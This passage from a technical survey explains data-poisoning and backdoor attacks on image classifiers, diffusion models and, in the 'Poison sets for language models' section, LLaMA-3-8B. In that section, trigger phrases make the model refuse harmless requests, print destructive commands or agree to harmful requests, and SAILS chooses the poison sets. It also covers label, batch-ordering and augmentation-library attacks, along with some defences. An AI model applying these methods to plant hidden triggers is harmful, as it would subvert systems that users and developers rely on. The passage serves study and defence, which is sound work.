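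It can be hard to measure how visible a trigger is. Li and colleagues compared their poisoned images with images that had a nearly transparent square in the corner. Their own images were further from the originals by standard measures of distortion, but they judged the square easier to see, especially against a dark background.

*Everyone Can Attack* uses ordinary lossy image compression, such as JPEG, as $T$, which needs no design work. Compression discards colour detail that people hardly notice, and the traces it leaves serve as the trigger. When 1% of the images were poisoned and falsely labelled as one target class, the attack success rate was 88% on MNIST and 99–100% on CIFAR-10, on a road-sign dataset and on a celebrity-face dataset.

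In the same experiments, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues kept the trigger and the poisoning rate fixed but replaced the constant target with the shift-by-one rule. Success dropped from 88% to 1% on MNIST, and to between 73% and 81% on the other datasets. With 5% of the data poisoned, shift-by-one success on MNIST rose back to 95%. They also report nearly 100% success with correct labels, but at poisoning rates of around 10%.

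A trigger that common software adds automatically makes it harder for an attacker to stay hidden, because users might set off the backdoor by accident. Three of the four datasets held images without lossy compression, so saving a similar picture as a JPEG might be enough. A test of clean accuracy on the stored images wouldn't reveal this. The celebrity photographs were already JPEGs, yet clean accuracy on them was still 80%, about the same as for another published attack on that dataset. The network had therefore probably learned to recognise the traces of an additional compression.

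### Warping, and triggers that need help from the trainer

A slight elastic warp of the image seems to fit the formula equally well. The 2021 attack WaNet uses such a warp, but its original method involves more than poisoned data. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet trains the network in three modes. In attack mode, 10% of the images get the warp and the target label. In noise mode, another 20% get the warp plus random noise and keep their true labels. The remaining images are unchanged. The noisy images presumably train the network to respond only to one exact warp.

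*Everyone Can Attack* describes noise mode as necessary for WaNet to be effective. It classes WaNet among the attacks that need access to the training process, so the published attack isn't poison-only. By this account, WaNet's modes change what the network trains on but not the loss formula.

In Abad and colleagues' tests, WaNet's success rate was at most 12% with 0.5% of the images poisoned and 59% with 2%. The networks were mostly frozen, and the tests didn't compare runs with and without noise mode, so it's unclear whether the warp is hard to learn or the training conditions were wrong for it. Either way, an attacker could not have replaced a patch with this warp and expected the same results.

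BppAttack, whose trigger is based on colour, shows the same problem more directly. It reduces the number of shades in an image, a change so faint that the original attack relied on false labels and control over training to make the network learn it. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the trigger without either, poisoning 2.5% of CIFAR-10, and reported an ASR of 8.2%. The paper then redesigned the trigger to reduce some colours more than others, and this version reached 76.6% with correct labels and ordinary training. The general method therefore carried over to a setting without control of training, but only after the trigger was changed.

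### Real objects

Physical objects such as sunglasses are convenient triggers because the attacker doesn't have to edit the input when the model is in use, but they are harder to learn because a real object looks different in every photograph. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), Dao, Doan and Wong argue that a network memorises a digital copy of an object as one fixed pattern but has to generalise to recognise the real object.

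They tested this on faces and animals, using their own photographs of volunteers and cats with various objects. One attack pasted a digital copy of the object into training images and gave them false labels. Another added falsely labelled photographs of the real object to the training set. Their own attack used gradient matching, as *Sleeper Agent* did, to make faint changes to correctly labelled images of the target class, so the training set contained neither the object nor false labels. The table gives the attack success rate on photographs of the real objects, for victims who fine-tuned a whole pretrained network.

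| Object | Digital copy, false labels | Real photographs, false labels | Faint changes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The digital copies did much worse for every object. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' mixed results with real glasses, and suggests that the single photograph of a stop sign in BadNets was an easy case. In the same tests, Turner and colleagues' clean-label method averaged 1% or less with digital copies of the objects.

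The true-label results look remarkable, given that less than 0.3% of the training images were poisoned. When Dao and colleagues amplified the faint changes to these images, the outlines of sunglasses and tennis balls became visible, so the poison had in effect hidden the object's features in the training set. But this attacker needs many photographs of the object, and half of the photographs used to measure success had also been available for preparing the poison. The attacker also has to know the victim's architecture. When the poison was prepared on one architecture and the victim used another, the tennis ball trigger worked at most 2.4% of the time. Preparing the poison on four architectures together raised success to between 37% and 94%, but those four included every architecture the victims used.

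### When the trigger in use differs from the one in training

The object experiments are one test of how far a trigger can change after training and still work. In another, Li and colleagues gave each test image the pattern the encoder had made for a different image. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, probably because faces resemble one another and so do the patterns made for them. How closely a "sample-specific" trigger is tied to its own image therefore depends on the dataset.

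Compression triggers carry over better from WEBP, a newer image format, to JPEG than from JPEG to WEBP. Backdoors trained on WEBP images responded to JPEG compression 86–100% of the time. Those trained on JPEG images responded to WEBP compression 97% of the time on road signs but only 41–43% of the time on the other three datasets.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, built an attack around such a change. The victim's training data contains a single trigger, which they call the anchor, and the attacker later uses a family of other triggers that never appeared in training. Their explanation concerns the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers from which the last layers compute a score for each class. Let $\gamma$ be the target class's lead over the next-best class at the average representation of anchor-triggered images. Let $\Lambda$ be a limit on how fast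 any class score can change as the representation moves. If a new trigger puts an image at a distance of at most $\rho$ from that average, the target's score can fall by at most $\Lambda\rho$ and a rival's score can rise by at most $\Lambda\rho$. The target class is still ahead if

$$2\Lambda\rho < \gamma$$

If a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images with the new trigger lie within the distance $\rho$, the attack success rate is at least $1-\delta$. The attacker can't measure these quantities on the victim's network, so they choose the triggers on a surrogate network. The argument therefore assumes that the quantities don't differ too much between the two networks.

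The experiments support the assumption for the networks tested. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the unseen triggers had an average ASR of at least 90% in every combination of five datasets and five network designs. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 percentage points, which a careful victim might notice.

On CIFAR-10, however, new triggers worked only within a limited range. The family that Feng and colleagues had fitted to the anchor worked 97.1% of the time. Random variations within the same range worked 75% of the time, or 93.5% if the attacker kept only those whose representations were close to the anchor's. Variations outside that range worked 10.1% of the time, about what chance would give with ten classes. The default experiments use false labels. Feng and colleagues write that the theory also covers correctly labelled poison whenever the anchor meets their conditions, but this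 follows from their assumptions, not from an experiment.

### Which examples to poison

Most of the attacks described so far pick the examples to poison at random, so when the budget is small, success depends heavily on which examples are picked. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 23 images of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by adding a patch and giving them false labels. Over five random draws, the attack's success rate averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points.

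Their own method, DFCS, chooses images that together represent the whole pool. It describes each image by its features in a publicly available pretrained network and looks for a set $S$ that makes the average distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image small:

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\; \min_{s \in S} \|h_i - h_s\|^2$$

Here $C$ is the pool of candidates outside the target class and $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$. DFCS approximates the best set by dividing the pool into as many clusters as there are images to poison and taking the most central image from each.

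With a patch and a blended trigger, each tested on three datasets, DFCS had an average attack success rate of 96.30%, compared with about 83% for random choice. Clean accuracy was nearly the same as without an attack. DFCS also beat five other selection methods in all six settings, by an average of 4.6 points over the best of them. A variant designed to leave no candidate far from a chosen image tended to pick unusual images, and its success rate was only about 51% in the setting where it was tested. This suggests that typical images are more useful here than rare ones.

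DFCS selects images without using the trigger, so an attacker can add any trigger to the same selected images. The main results cover only two triggers, both with false labels, so they don't show whether the selection helps with every trigger. On Imagenette, the patch attack used 23 images and the blended attack used 94. The number of images determines the clusters, so the two attacks could not have used the same set. *Diversity Matters* leaves clean-label attacks to future work.

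When the poisoned images keep their correct labels, a different kind of image seems to work best. Wu and colleagues first trained a trial model and looked for "hard" images of the target class, which the model repeatedly learned and then misclassified again. They also favored images that the model had confused with many different classes. The figures below are attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned.

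| Trigger | Random images | Often-forgotten images | Best combination of both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.2% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Blended pattern | 53.4% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Fewer shades of blue | 1.4% | 74.4% | 82.5% |

Turner and colleagues' account of clean-label poisoning suggests why the two methods select different images. Any poisoned image with a false label pushes the network towards the trigger, so the attacker can choose images for variety, but when the labels are true, mainly the hard images have this effect. None of these papers tests the explanation directly, but if it is right, an attacker who changes the labelling rule should also reconsider which images to poison.

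Wu and colleagues found that the best balance between their two criteria depended on the trigger, with larger blended patterns working best when variety of confusion had more weight. But the evidence that size determines the best balance is thin. For one of the four pattern sizes, the best two weightings differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best weighting for the same patch changed with the poisoning rate. Combining parts of the method can also weaken the attack. In a separate set of runs, a patch attack with selected images and a redesigned patch succeeded 86% of the time, but adding a preference for images in which the patch was hard to see lowered this to 78%.

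### Poison sets for language models

The choice of which examples to poison can matter even more in language models. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from 2024, on clean question-and-answer pairs plus two to nine poisoned ones. They used three backdoors, in which a fixed phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, print a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. Across the three backdoors, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, although the model, clean data and number of poisoned examples stayed the same within each.

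That range spans all three backdoors, so it is wider than the range shown for any single one, but the differences within one backdoor are still large. In a small-scale version of the refusal backdoor, random sets of four examples succeeded 4% of the time on average, and the best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%. A set found by the search method SAILS reached 72%.

SAILS searches over whole sets because the examples interact. Muhamed and colleagues split the success of a set $S$ into a baseline $a_0$, a contribution $a_i$ from each example, a correction $b_{ij}$ for each pair, and further corrections for larger groups:

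$$\text{success of } S \;=\; a_0 \;+\; \sum_{i \in S} a_i \;+\; \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} \;+\; \text{larger groups}$$

Methods that score each example separately keep only the terms with $a_i$. They miss the $b_{ij}$ terms, which are negative when two examples are redundant and positive when they reinforce each other. In the refusal test, a set built up one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%.

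To find good sets, SAILS trains a small model to predict a set's success from its text, ranks a very large number of candidate sets and tests only the most promising. The victim's training loss never changes, but the attacker needs a model to experiment on and has to fine-tune it many times, about 1,500 in the main tests. A defender can also use SAILS to estimate the worst case, which tests on random sets can badly understate.

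Muhamed and colleagues also used the search on a model that writes shell commands, a shopping agent, and a very large model that they could reach only through a fine-tuning service. On the shopping agent, the selected set did only slightly better than the best random set, 91% to 84%. On the very large model, a selected pair of examples reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best random pair. When tested on nine other models, sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat the best of ten random sets on six models for two of the backdoors, and on four for the destructive command.

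A good set also depends on what the backdoor is meant to do. The refusal and command backdoors used the same trigger phrase and the same kind of source text, but open-ended requests for descriptions worked best for refusals, and short factual questions for commands. The amount of clean data matters too. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the selected sets fixed, success fell to 0% if each training step used the entire dataset. With the small random batches that most training uses, success still reached 71% in some runs.

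## Attacks that change only labels, data order or augmentation

The poison-only attacks on image classifiers described so far all alter some training images. Other attackers leave every stored image unchanged and instead change the labels, the choice and order of batches, or the random transformations that training software applies to images. The victim minimises the ordinary loss in each case, but the attackers need very different kinds of access.

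### Mislabelling images that share a feature

Companies often collect their own images and pay outsiders to label them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) considers an annotator who can mislabel a small share of the images but can't alter any, add new ones or interfere with training. The trigger must therefore be something that some images already contain.

For example, if every photograph taken on a cloudy day is labelled as the target class, the network may learn to associate clouds with that class. Any cloudy photograph would then trigger the backdoor, as would a sunny one that the attacker had edited to look cloudy.

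In the experiments, the feature was more artificial. Rong and colleagues scored each image by a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner and relabelled the images with the highest scores. A network can easily learn this simple rule. To use the backdoor, the attacker changes the corner pixels just enough to raise the score. The table gives attack success rates with 5% of the images selected for relabelling. The success rate by chance would be about 10%.

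| Dataset and network | Images that already had the feature | Images edited to have it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

At 2%, most of the edited images failed to set off the backdoor. Rong and colleagues also expect complicated data augmentation to disrupt the attack, and they did not test the attack against defences.

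A natural trigger also costs accuracy, which a patch that appears in no clean image mostly doesn't. If 5% of the training images have the feature, about 5% of clean test images will have it too, and a backdoored network misclassifies most of them. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of those images would belong to the target class anyway. A success rate of 90% on the rest would cost roughly

$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.04$$

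or four percentage points of accuracy. Rong and colleagues call the drop at higher poisoning rates "quite slight", but a victim with a correctly labelled test set could well notice four points.

### Finding a feature that needs fewer false labels

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tried to reduce this problem by looking for features that a network can learn from very few false labels. Their method, GCB, trains an image generator to make two versions of a picture, with and without a certain feature. Nobody chooses the feature in advance. A second network checks that the results look like real images from the dataset, which keeps the feature close to something that real images contain. A third network learns to tell the two versions apart, and training rewards the generator for making this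 easy. The generator also receives each picture's class, which discourages it from using a feature that the victim needs for the real task.

The attacker then runs the third network on the real training images and mislabels those in which it detects the feature most strongly. When the victim's model is in use, the generator adds the feature to any image the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker uses special losses only to train their own networks.

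Across six datasets, GCB had an average attack success rate of 92.1% with 0.5% of the images mislabelled, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The baseline that Xu and colleagues highlight needed 10% false labels to reach a success rate of 50.9%, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. With only 0.1% of the images mislabelled, about 50 images, GCB succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% of the time on CIFAR-100.

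Much of the attack's success comes from the learned feature. When Xu and colleagues instead relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 42.9%, compared with 100% for the learned feature at the same poisoning rate.

An attacker doesn't need to see the whole dataset either. With access to a tenth of it, GCB reached a success rate of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, so a single annotator on a large project might be able to carry out the attack. Software for finding label errors did not help, because it flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, and the model had learned these false labels with high confidence. Of nine backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, six left the success rate at 100%, and the best reduced it to 23.9%.

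### False labels for a trigger that no image contains

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that the feature doesn't even have to be in the training images. Their attack, FLIP, starts with a trigger of the attacker's choice. The attacker trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset and saves their parameters along the way. From a saved point $\theta_k$, one training step on a poisoned batch leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A step on the same batch with clean images and adjusted labels leads to some other point $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to make the gap between the two small:

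$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

At this stage each label is a set of probabilities over the classes. The attacker then picks the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class and relabels each one with that class alone. *Sleeper Agent* used faint pixel changes to imitate the gradient of the attacker's objective, and FLIP does something similar with labels.

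With 1,000 false labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack with 3% false labels and got 99.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about three points. When they used a patch in one corner as the trigger, the success rate was only 32.4%. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners, so the choice of trigger affects the success rate even though the trigger appears in no training image.

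Xu and colleagues found FLIP much weaker. In their tests, getting an average success rate above 50% often lowered accuracy by more than eight points, and the attack depended heavily on knowing the victim's architecture. Jha and colleagues report that it still works without full knowledge of the architecture or the data. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Jha and colleagues mainly tried to redirect one class, such as trucks, to another, while Xu and colleagues tried to redirect every class to a single target, which is harder.

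Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a "student" model on clean images with a "teacher" model's predictions as labels. Jha and colleagues found that when the teacher had a conventional backdoor with a 99.8% attack success rate, the student's rate was only 0.2%. A version of FLIP that controls the teacher's predicted probabilities did get the backdoor into the student, so whoever shares the teacher model could be the attacker.

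Since the images are intact, a defender can check the labels against them. Dey and Islam did this with a public image model that had never seen the dataset's labels, deleting images that looked more like another class than their own. For an attack that made a model classify triggered trucks as deer, deleting 6% of the dataset and retraining cut the success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. On three pairs of more similar classes, including dogs and cats, about 24% of triggered images still produced the target class. When an attacker who knew about the check chose the false labels to evade it, the check caught only 1.4% of them on dogs and cats.

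### Choosing which clean batches the model sees

An attacker can influence training even if every image and label is correct, because a model learns from one batch at a time. Each batch's gradient depends on the parameters that earlier batches have left behind. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the parameters after $N$ batches as approximately

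$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

where $L_j$ is the ordinary loss on batch $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came before which, and random ordering normally keeps it from pushing the model consistently in a bad direction.

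The simplest attacks only make the model less accurate. When Shumailov and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 batches by loss, without changing which images each batch held, test accuracy fell from 90.5% to about 79%. The same attack barely affected a news article classifier, and it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two points if the victim drew new batches in every pass through the data. Sorting the individual images, so that each batch held images with similar losses, was far more destructive. Once the sorting began, the CIFAR-10 models did little better than guessing, which a victim would be very likely to notice.

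Planting a backdoor takes more work. The attacker's code secretly prepares a batch $\hat X$ of triggered images with the target label and computes the gradient that it would produce. It then searches the clean data for a batch $X$ with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X}\; \big\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat X, \theta_k) - \nabla_\theta L(X, \theta_k)\big\|$$

The victim's model trains only on $X$, never on $\hat X$. The attack can still work because a training step uses only the combined gradient of a batch, and batches of quite different images can have similar combined gradients. But if the clean gradients all lie along one line, for instance, no selection of clean images can match a gradient that points in another direction. A larger dataset gives the attacker more combinations to choose from.

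Shumailov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model normally for ten epochs (full passes through the data) and then fed it a small number of chosen batches. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern and the attacker could read the victim's model, 69% to 91% of triggered images were classified as the target class, depending on the batch size. When the attacker had to use a surrogate model, the rate was 49% to 68%. It was more than 99% with conventional poisoning and about 10% for an untouched model.

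Results also varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points for the flag-like trigger. A trigger made of white lines reached 34% at best, and no more than 18% with a surrogate. Clean accuracy was only about 80% with or without the attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on a fully trained model.

"Ordering" is a loose name for this attack, because the attacker can also repeat some images and leave others out. The model then trains on a different mixture from the one the victim intended, although the files on disk are unchanged. Favouring some images is like giving them more weight in the average loss, which arguably changes the training objective. Poisoned examples also change that average, and in both cases the attacker leaves the loss function itself unchanged.

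Shumailov and colleagues stress that the surrogate version of the attack requires no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. But the attacker's code has to read the batches during training, train a surrogate alongside the victim's model and control what the victim's model gets next. They suggest that this code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, or the software that samples or preloads data. Getting code into any of these is much harder than mislabelling images.

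### Moving the attack into augmentation

Developers train most image classifiers with data augmentation, randomly flipping, cropping, blurring or otherwise changing images so that the model learns to ignore such changes. They often take the augmentation code from open-source libraries. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a malicious library could use this step to plant a backdoor without altering the stored dataset.

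One attack performs BadNets-style poisoning during training. The library applies a particular transformation to some images and replaces their labels with the target class. With a 45-degree rotation as the trigger, the attack succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 image, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without an attack. The false labels exist only in memory, but anyone who inspected the augmented data would find them.

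Another attack uses an image generator that is supposed to produce new variations of a training image. Given a handwritten 1, the malicious generator sometimes draws a 0 with a trigger on it. The library leaves the label as 1, so the classifier learns to read triggered 0s as 1s. Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the library never edits a label, but it is clean-label only in a narrow sense, since the label is wrong for the image the classifier sees. The attack also reduced clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.3% to 83.3% in the best case.

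The third attack uses no false labels and borrows the gradient-matching idea from Shumailov and colleagues. It modifies AugMix, an augmentation method that blends an image with several transformed copies of itself in random proportions. The malicious version instead chooses the proportions so that a clean batch produces nearly the same gradient as a poisoned one. Because the proportions can vary continuously, the code can adjust them by gradient descent, which matched the poisoned gradient more closely than trying random batches did.

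On CIFAR-10, this attack reached a success rate of 95.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. Rance and colleagues compare the success rate with the 91% that Shumailov and colleagues reported, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and the best results came at different batch sizes. In the AugMix test, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model. AugMix normally includes an additional loss term, which Rance and colleagues left out, so their experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work against the full method. The search for proportions also slows training noticeably, and someone who read the source code carefully could find it.

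*Flareon* (2022) describes an attack that adds motion-based triggers through a small change to augmentation code. The attack alters neither the labels nor the training loss, and the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the victim's model.

### Loss-free attacks that need access to the pipeline

| Attack | Stored dataset | What reaches the loss function | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | Images intact, some labels false | The same images and labels | An annotator, or the supplier of a teacher model |
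| Chosen batches | Unchanged | Real images with true labels, in a mixture the attacker chose | Someone with code in the storage or data-loading system |
| Rotation with relabelling | Unchanged | Rotated images with false labels | The author of an augmentation library |
| Malicious AugMix | Unchanged | Ordinary-looking augmented images with true labels | The author of an augmentation library |

All four attacks leave the training loss unchanged, but only false labels from a dishonest annotator clearly count as a poison-only attack. The other three need the attacker's code to run inside the victim's training pipeline, which is about as much access as a blind backdoor requires.

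The rotation attack is very close to a blind backdoor, which also relies on triggered, relabelled images made in memory. The blind attacker's code adds a second loss for these images, while the malicious library puts them into the batch, so the victim's own loss is computed on them. Whether an attack counts as loss-altering can therefore depend on which part of the codebase the attacker compromised.

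The signed computational graph that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed would probably miss a malicious data loader or augmentation library, because both act before the batch enters the graph. Checking the stored dataset would also miss them. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness used to select batches, and Rance and colleagues recommend checking both the source code and the output of any external augmentation library.

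## Diffusion models trained with the standard loss on a poisoned image set

A classifier takes an image and outputs a label, while a text-to-image generator takes a caption and outputs an image. If an attacker stamps a pattern on some training images, a classifier can learn to respond to the pattern, but a generator learns to draw it. The first attacks on diffusion models were designed to put the trigger in the input, as in a usual backdoor, and this required changing more than the training data.

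### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Training starts with an ordinary image $x_0$. The software picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one at the first step to nearly zero at the last. Where it equals 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number and tries to predict the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of its predictions:

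$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

To generate an image, the software begins with pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise each time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ applies to step $t$ alone, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The program that runs this loop is called a sampler. It can take a thousand steps to make one image, but faster samplers take fewer, and many of them add no fresh noise.

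A text-to-image model also receives a caption $c$, so its prediction is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Stable Diffusion, the open model that many of these papers attack, works on a compressed version of the image and uses a separate text encoder to turn the caption into numbers. During generation, the software usually computes each prediction twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerates the difference. This technique, called guidance, makes the image follow the caption more closely.

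### Triggers in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, an attack on models that generate images without captions. The attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. In one experiment, a model that normally generated faces generated one particular cat whenever its starting noise contained a picture of eyeglasses.

The mixing formula shows why an attacker can't get this result by poisoning data alone. A stored image enters the mixture with weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is nearly zero at the last step. Anything stamped on the image has practically vanished by then, so the network never sees starting noise with a trigger in it and can't learn what to do with it. BadDiffusion therefore uses a different mixture for the poisoned examples:

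$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the image that the attacker wants and $r$ is a training image with the trigger added. As $t$ grows, $y$ fades out and $r$ fades in. The network has to learn to remove $r$ along with the noise, so the attacker also changes the loss on these examples to

$$\big\|\epsilon + k_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\big\|^2$$

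where $k_t$ is a fixed number for each step.

Poisoning 5% of the images was enough in most settings on CIFAR-10, and 20% was enough on a set of celebrity faces. Chou and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. At poisoning rates below 30%, the backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored about as well as the clean model or better, so a user who checked only FID would have had no reason to suspect them.

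*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) made similar changes but allowed more kinds of target. Triggered noise could produce images of a class in the original training set, images of a class outside it, or one specific picture. The attack success rate was up to 96.9% for a class in the original set and above 98% in every test with a class outside it. The attacker also needs a special sampler to turn triggered noise into the target, while ordinary users keep the standard one.

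TrojDiff alters the training loss, even though its squared error has the standard formula and the network still predicts $\epsilon$. The attacker changes the mixing step to add the trigger to the network's input. The training loss is an average over these mixtures, so changing how they are made changes the objective.

*VillanDiffusion*, a second paper by Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), explained that BadDiffusion fails with samplers that add no fresh noise because they need a correction twice as large to cancel the trigger. VillanDiffusion adjusts the loss to suit the sampler, and on CIFAR-10 it worked with a range of standard samplers at a poisoning rate of about 10%. Clipping pixel values to their normal range at every step had stopped BadDiffusion, but against VillanDiffusion, with most of the other samplers, it spoiled clean images and left the backdoor working.

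### An argument that data poisoning cannot work

In the introduction to *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues wrote that traditional data poisoning doesn't work on diffusion models, because these models learn the score function of the data distribution and not the distribution itself. The score function gives the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. A network that minimises the standard loss perfectly learns a rescaled version of it:

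$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) = -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log q_t(x_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of the training images after mixing with noise at step $t$.

This argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The score depends on $q_t$, which includes any poisoned images in the training set, so a model that learned the score perfectly would generate poisoned images about as often as they occur in the data. The mixing formula implies that poisoning alone can't teach the model to react to a pattern in its starting noise, but this doesn't rule out other effects.

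The attack on text-to-image models in the same paper is close to a counterexample. Its trigger is a word or symbol in the caption, and its loss is

$$\eta_c\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 + \eta_p\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\big\|^2$$

where $y_t$ is the target image mixed with noise and $c'$ is a caption containing the trigger. Both terms are the standard loss, one computed on a clean pair of image and caption and the other on a poisoned pair. Both weights were one in the experiments. A victim who trained normally on a dataset containing both sets of pairs would minimise the same sum.

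Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with this loss without changing its text encoder. The backdoor worked well if the trigger substantially changed the encoder's output. If the change was small, the model could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and tended to generate the target for both. Every clean pair had a poisoned counterpart, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small share of poisoned pairs would be enough to implant the backdoor.

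### BadNets applied to an image generator

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that changes only the dataset. They list BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as also changing the training objective and the sampling process. This is slightly too broad for sampling, because only TrojDiff has its own sampler. The other two attacks use standard samplers and only add the trigger to the starting noise.

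They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two small datasets, ImageNette and Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 images each. Each caption for Stable Diffusion was "A photo of a" followed by the class name. As in BadNets, the attacker chose a target class, took between 1% and 20% of the images from the other classes, added a trigger to each and gave them the target's caption. The trigger was either a small black-and-white square or a faint cartoon blended into the whole picture. The target on ImageNette was "garbage truck", and no real garbage truck in the training set carried a trigger.

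Pan and colleagues asked an ImageNette model poisoned with the square at a 10% rate for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck. Only 26.1% were normal. Another 54% showed something else with the square, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square, and 0.5% showed something else without the square.

Requests for the other classes gave images of normal quality, as these FID scores at a 10% poisoning rate show:

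| Training set | Clean model | Square | Blended cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| ImageNette | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Caltech15 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 45.4 |

To use BadDiffusion's backdoor, someone puts a trigger into the input and gets a chosen image back. In this experiment, an ordinary request for a garbage truck is likely to produce a spoiled picture, and the "trigger" is part of the output. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's inputs but can't control when the effect appears, and a victim who tries the target prompt a few times will see it. Strictly speaking, this is closer to targeted poisoning of one prompt than to a backdoor. Nightshade and Silent Branding, two later data-only attacks on text-to-image models, also change what ordinary prompts produce.

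### Trigger amplification

Pan and colleagues found that the trigger is more common in generated images than in the training data, which they call "trigger amplification". In the ImageNette test, 73.4% of the generated images contained the square, compared with a poisoning rate of 10%. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because all the poisoned images had the same caption. If each of the ten classes has 1,000 images, a 10% rate adds 900 triggered images to the 1,000 real garbage truck images, so 47% of the training images with that caption contain the square.

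The table gives the fairer comparison. The training shares come from Pan and colleagues' formula, assuming that ImageNette's classes are the same size.

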